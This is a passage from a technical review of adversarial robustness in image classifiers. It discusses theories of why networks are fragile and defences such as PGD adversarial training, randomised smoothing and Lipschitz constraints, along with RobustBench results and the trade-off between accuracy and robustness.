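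For networks with activation functions, Gao and colleagues compare two routes to another class, one straight to its nearest example and the other along the gradient of the logit gap. If the angle between the routes is *θ* and the gap is about equally steep along both, the gradient route is shorter by a factor of cos *θ*. They tested this on four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. Changes with an L2 length of about 5.8 were enough to make the network classify a spaniel as an Afghan hound. These changes were 6% to 8% of half the distance between the paired photographs, compared with the 3% to 8% that the theory predicted.

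The prediction matches the measured ratio because it includes the measured steepness of the gap along the straight route as well as the angle. In three of the four pairs, the average cosine was between 0.002 and 0.004, about 20 to 30 times smaller than the measured ratio, so the gap must have been far steeper along that route than at the original photograph. The evidence supports compression as one part of the explanation, and the team's short version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

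Gao and colleagues also argue that a non-robust feature may be part of a robust feature. In the example with four dots, the vertical position is fragile by itself, but the zigzag boundary depends on both the vertical and horizontal positions. Removing the vertical position from the data would make the task harder for a robust classifier. They cite a 2023 paper by Ang Li and others, which found that networks trained on supposedly robust features remain highly fragile under stronger attacks. The 48.20% that Ilyas's team measured may therefore be too high.

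### Features that share neurons

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial inputs to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Suppose a network stores each feature as a direction in a hidden layer, and the direction for "whiskers" overlaps with those of 500 other features. One unit of any of these features adds 0.1 to the whiskers score, so lowering each of them by 0.02 lowers the score by 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1. This change has an L2 length of about 0.45, while a network with a separate neuron for each feature would need to change the whiskers feature by 1.

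Sharing can therefore bring a boundary closer, just as many small changes to pixels can. The example is too simple to show how much sharing contributes to the short distance to the boundary in image classifiers, and sharing could also be a side effect of whatever else makes a network fragile.

### How much of the input space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues study all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than individual features. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these inputs fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class fill only about 10 to 20. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the confidently classified inputs. The difference also appears in larger images. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the confidently classified inputs fill over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

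In the team's simplified model, each extra dimension of the region lowers the expected squared distance from a random point to it by one sixth. When they measured the squared distance in trained networks, starting from random static, it was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero as the number of dimensions rose.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy. This correlation does not establish which causes which, because a close boundary can itself raise the dimension count. None of these networks was trained to have fewer dimensions. A stronger test would train for that directly and check whether robust accuracy rises.

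A network may not need very low-dimensional regions to become considerably more robust. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with zero for the standard network, although its regions had between 1,397 dimensions for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. At the other extreme, a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had regions of only 80 to 140 dimensions for deer, dogs and horses, and some samples from these regions were recognisable animals. Samples from most other regions looked like noise.

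Salvatore and colleagues found equally large regions in CLIP, which is trained to match images with text rather than to sort them into fixed classes. CLIP converts a picture and a description into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 formed a region with over 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

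CLIP provides weaker evidence about the distance from a photograph to the boundary. Real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description, and static reaches 0.25, so the 0.6 threshold excludes typical photographs of the thing described. A meaningless string of letters also gave a region of about the same dimension as a real description. The high dimension may therefore mainly reflect how easily gradient search can raise any similarity score from a random start.

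## Train so that the boundary lies farther away

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images. Before each weight update, it alters the images to increase the network's error as much as possible within a size limit, then trains on the altered images. The best CIFAR-10 network on the main public leaderboard classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, while a standard network classifies none correctly. Adversarial training takes much more computation and data than standard training, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

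### The inner search and the weight update

Standard training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the average of the worst loss within the limit instead:

minimise over *θ* the average of max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *y* for the correct class and *δ* for any change of at most *ε*. For each minibatch, the training program

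1. holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point,
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, with their original labels,
3. updates the weights as in standard training.

The search has to be redone each time because the worst change depends on the current weights. The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though changing the weights changes which alterations are worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

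For the small network from the earlier sections, with input (2, 1) and an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the worst allowed change moves the input to (2.1, 0.9) and reduces the logit gap from 2 to 1.6. A weight update of step size 0.1 at this altered input increases the L2 distance from (2, 1) to the boundary from 0.632 to 0.901, while the ordinary step increased it only to 0.818. Most of the difference comes from the error signal, which is larger (0.168 instead of 0.119) because the network is less confident about the altered input.

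The size limit, the number of inner steps and the size of each step vary with the data. The table includes settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and from four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

| Training run | L-infinity limit | Inner steps | Size of each step |
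|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 |
| Four ImageNet networks | 4/255 | 3 | software default |

The inner steps take up most of the computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step search makes each training step require nine times as much computation as a standard one. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running only one search per image, since each image gets a new random start every epoch.

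Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to when to stop training. In their 2014 experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the ordinary validation error levelled off while the error on altered validation images was still changing, so they used the error on altered images to decide when to stop.

### The exact form for a linear classifier

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the worst change has a formula, so no search is necessary. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1 and the score be *w · x* + *b*, which gives a cross-entropy loss of

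ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*y*(*w · x* + *b*)</sup>).

A change *δ* adds *y w · δ* to the score of the correct class. Each input number can move by at most *ε*, so it can lower that score by at most *ε* times the absolute size of its weight. The worst change does this for every input at once and subtracts *ε*‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> in total, where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss to minimise is therefore

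ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*y*(*w · x* + *b*) + *ε*‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub></sup>).

(Goodfellow and colleagues' version of the formula also multiplies the penalty by *y*, which gives the wrong sign for the class −1.)

With weights of −1 and 3, a score of 2 and a limit of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Subtracting it lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.513. If the score were 20, the same penalty would hardly change the loss. L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> to the loss itself, so it keeps penalising the weights however large the score is.

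The formula also shows which inputs a robust classifier should ignore. Roughly, increasing a weight helps only if its input differs between the classes by more than an attacker can change it. In the earlier example of a faint pattern, an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change every pixel by at least as much as the classes differ there, so adversarial training drives the pattern's weights towards zero.

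*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies gradient descent on this loss when some linear classifier without a bias gets every altered training point right. It proves that, for any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one that keeps the boundary as far as possible, in L2 distance, from the nearest altered point. An earlier proof covered only step sizes far smaller than anyone uses.

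One of their examples has two points of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and limits the attacker's changes to 0.25. Standard training leads towards weights in a 2 to 1 ratio. Adversarial training leads towards a weight of zero on the second input, because an attacker can erase that input's contribution at the first point. Convergence is very slow, with the error in the direction shrinking as ln ln *t* / ln *t*. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

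A well-chosen large step size speeds up training in standard logistic regression, but Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training has no such general guarantee. For any number of steps *T* above a minimum, they construct a training example on which the loss stays above a fixed value throughout, whatever the step size. The penalty pulls small weights towards zero just as hard as large ones, so small weights keep jumping across zero and the loss keeps rising from time to time. The example is extreme, though. For 100 steps, it has 1.6 billion inputs, all but one of them tiny.

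They also trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and measured sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. In standard training, sharpness usually rose to about 2 divided by the step size and stayed near that value. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then gradually fell. They didn't measure how sharpness affects the distance to the boundary.

### From one gradient step to many

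Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical in 2014 by replacing the inner search with a single gradient-sign step. They averaged the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error on gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error at 86% to 90%. However, when the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

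The 17.9% figure applies only to the kind of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit on changes was large, networks trained on gradient-sign images had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. A single step produces a very restricted set of altered images, and a network can learn to classify those correctly while still misclassifying others within the limit. When the limit is small, the loss is often nearly linear, so one step finds much the same changes as many steps, and single-step training works reasonably well.

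For example, at the input (1, 2) in the small network, the gradient-sign step never reaches the boundary. Training on the altered point would therefore not correct any error, although PGD can find a misclassified point within a limit of 1.6.

Mądry and colleagues altered each training image in many small steps from a random start, trained only on the altered images, and chose larger networks. To check this search method, PGD, they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at quite different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that one run is usually enough, but it can't rule out a rare, much worse change that following gradients would miss.

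Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and at least 89.3% under every attack they tried at a limit of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after a gradient-sign step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 defence under attack only slightly further, to 44.04%, so most of the robustness was real.

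Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later improved single-step training in *Fast is better than free* by starting the step from a random point within the limit. Their CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on *RobustBench*, the leaderboard maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. This is almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' result, with a fraction of the computation.

### Other ways to move the boundary

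Weight decay adds almost no computation, but it is too indiscriminate because it penalises all large weights, including those an attacker can't exploit together. Goodfellow and colleagues found that on MNIST, even an L1 weight decay of 0.0025 on the first layer left a maxout network with over 5% error on its own training set. Weaker decay allowed the network to train but brought no benefit, whereas adversarial training worked with a perturbation limit of 0.25.

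An input-gradient penalty makes the loss less steep around each training image. For a small limit, the loss after the worst L-infinity change is approximately

*L* + *ε* × (sum of the absolute input gradients),

so researchers can minimise this expression without searching for altered images. At (2, 1) in the small network, the absolute gradients sum to 0.477. For *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 0.175, close to the true worst value of 0.184. For *ε* = 0.4, it gives 0.318 instead of 0.513, because the loss gets steeper on the way to the boundary.

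The penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which takes extra computation but less than a search with many steps. RobustBench lists a Swin-L vision transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with this kind of penalty on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy is 53.82%, about nine tenths of the 59.56% that an adversarially trained Swin-L reaches. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is slightly higher (79.36% against 78.92%).

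Other researchers limit the network's slope by design, for example by keeping the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1. The Lipschitz bound then becomes a usable guarantee. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so a logit gap above √2 × 1.74 = 2.46 proves that no such change can flip the class. Computing the guarantee takes only one forward pass. But the limit applies everywhere and in every direction, which makes it harder for the network to fit the training data. The network also can't widen its logit gaps just by scaling up the last layer.

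Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without restricting the network. It adds bell-curve noise of standard deviation *σ* to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class receives a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, no change shorter than

*σ* × *z*(1 − *p*)

in L2 length can alter the result, where *z* is the bell-curve function from the section on the number of inputs. With *σ* = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

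The true share of votes can only be estimated, so guaranteeing a longer distance takes many more copies. If 1,000 copies all agree, the share is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a distance of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the guaranteed distance rises only to 0.95. More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, use noise with less computation. They add it to the image once, then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and so keeps edges sharp. They process images this way during both training and use. They argue that noise moves an altered image out of a thin region of errors, while filtering brings it back from a region far from natural images.

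With standard training on CIFAR-10, combining noise and filtering raised accuracy under an L-infinity attack from 0.2% to 36.5%. Noise alone raised it to 25.5% and filtering alone to 1.0%, so the combined gain was larger than the two separate gains added together. Accuracy was only 18.9% against an attack that averages gradients over many random draws of the noise, so part of the gain came from the noise making the attacker's gradients less reliable.

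Stalder and colleagues then combined the method with adversarial training. Their largest network reached 74.32% under AutoAttack, slightly above the previous record of 73.71%, with about 35% of the training computation. It reached 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack designed for random defences, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.12%, compared with 93.68% for the previous record holder. They say that the filter may hide gradients. The method still helped against a custom attack that works around this, but it helped less when larger changes to the image were allowed. The saving in computation is therefore better established than the new record.

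### More data and larger networks

A classifier can need more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. Suppose each input has 3,072 numbers, which follow a fixed pattern of 1s and −1s for one class and the same pattern with its signs flipped for the other. Each number also has noise added, with a standard deviation of 3. A single training example can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. A new example of the same class then scores about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 526, so the classifier is almost always right.

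If an attacker can change each number by 0.5, they can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. Those weights are mostly noise and have an average size of 2.5, so the score falls by about 3,880 and the classifier gets about 94% of new examples wrong. Averaging ten training examples removes much of the noise and reduces the average weight size to 1.14. The attack then lowers the score by about 1,750, and nearly every new example stays on the correct side of the boundary.

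Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that one example can be enough for high accuracy on data of this kind, however large the number of inputs *d*, if the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of *d*. They also proved that, with the same noise, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as *ε*²√*d* to produce a robust classifier.

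Robust networks may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with *p* weights that fits *n* training examples with *d* inputs each. Its Lipschitz constant *K* must be at least about

√(*nd* / *p*),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, *nd* is about 154 million. A network with a hundredth as many weights must therefore be about ten times as steep somewhere as one with 154 million.

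The law assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the network fits the training labels more closely than this randomness would let it predict new ones, and that the inputs spread out like points on a sphere. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so they may require fewer weights. The law also applies only to the steepest slope, which need not occur near an image.

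In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on the effect of network size, very small MNIST networks learned to classify digits with standard training but gave every digit the same class with PGD training. A robust boundary can need more bends, because a straight boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares of allowed changes around them.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how data and size work together. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, which they made with image generators because the real training set has only 50,000. The loss followed the formula

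*L* = *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup> + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the generated images are. With realistic images, the most efficient plan increases *N* and *D* at roughly the same rate.

The formula showed that earlier record-setting networks were too large for their training data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network with 267 million weights. A larger run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%.

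The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, no matter how large the network and data set are. Reaching the team's estimate of human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, while the record run took somewhat more than 10<sup>21</sup>. This prediction goes far beyond the measurements, so a better training method or network design could make it obsolete.

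Invalid test images may account for part of the limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong and judged 727 invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the altered images the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises that figure to 96.46% and the network's from 73.71% to 79.49%, so a large difference remains. The sample of people is very small, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision.

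### The best results in late 2026

The table gives the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for each data set and limit, with the same network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Data set | Limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
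| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' convolutional network holds the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. A Swin-L vision transformer holds the ImageNet record. RobustBench doesn't accept defences that rely on randomness, so it leaves out methods like Stalder and colleagues'. The leaderboard may also lag behind newer work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July that the most recent network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

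The ImageNet figure is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 one, because the ImageNet limit is half as large and there are 1,000 classes instead of ten. A standard ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of zero even at that smaller limit.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with published figures for standard networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 in L2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The direction of the difference is clear, but the sizes are approximate because the training recipes differed and about half of the comparisons used a related design when no figure existed for the exact one.

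Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and others as evidence that this loss is inherent. The faint and coarse patterns from the section on learned features show how it can be. A robust classifier has to give up the faint pattern, which is almost always right, for the coarse one, which is right 84% of the time before an attack at 8/255 and about 80% after it. No amount of data or computation can remove the conflict in this example.

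Classifiers of photographs may not have to trade accuracy for robustness. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on them. If new photographs are equally well separated, the loss of accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect training. Pang and others, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), instead blame the definition of robustness. They argue that training should not force the output to stay constant throughout the allowed range, because the right probabilities can change within it.

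Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the view that the effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the task. It improved accuracy on MNIST in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a larger network and reduced test error from 0.94% to 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' record robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard network on RobustBench. This comparison understates the loss of accuracy, though, because the robust network is larger and also learned from generated images. The best standard classifiers reach 99.5%.

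Combining networks can also change the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one, reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. Compared with the record network, it is 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images and 4 points less accurate under attack.

Claims to have reconciled accuracy and robustness depend on how researchers combine the two scores. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods on CIFAR-100 by the plain average of accuracy and robust accuracy. SOVR, an earlier robust method, scores 38.2 (52.1% accuracy and 24.3% robust accuracy), while a standard network of similar design, with 72.92% accuracy and zero robust accuracy, would score 36.5. The harmonic mean, which the paper also appears to use, is fairer because it gives the standard network zero.

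Robust networks trained on photographs have nearly always been less accurate than the best standard ones, though nobody has shown that this is unavoidable. More data has narrowed the difference on CIFAR-10, but it remains large on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class.

### Signs that the training has failed

During single-step training, accuracy under PGD may drop to almost zero within about an epoch, while accuracy under the gradient-sign step stays high or rises. The network has learned to make that one step harmless without moving the boundary farther away. Researchers can detect this collapse by running a multi-step attack on held-out images after every epoch, and then return to weights saved before it happened.

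Robust overfitting is more gradual. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy on test images can peak partway through training and then decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Stopping near the peak avoids most of this decline. Ordinary validation accuracy may keep improving throughout, so it isn't a reliable guide to when to stop.

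Other gains shrink when researchers search harder for errors. Rice and colleagues originally reported a robust accuracy of 58% for one CIFAR-10 network, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%. Bunzel reports that a more recent method, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would be the record. Croce and colleagues list the same network in second place at 73.10%, probably because a stronger attack later found more errors. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

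Robustness may also fail to carry over to changes not covered in training. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply when attacks went slightly beyond the training limit of 0.3. In one RobustBench test on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog changes many pixels by much more than 8/255, so training within that limit does not protect against it. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur.
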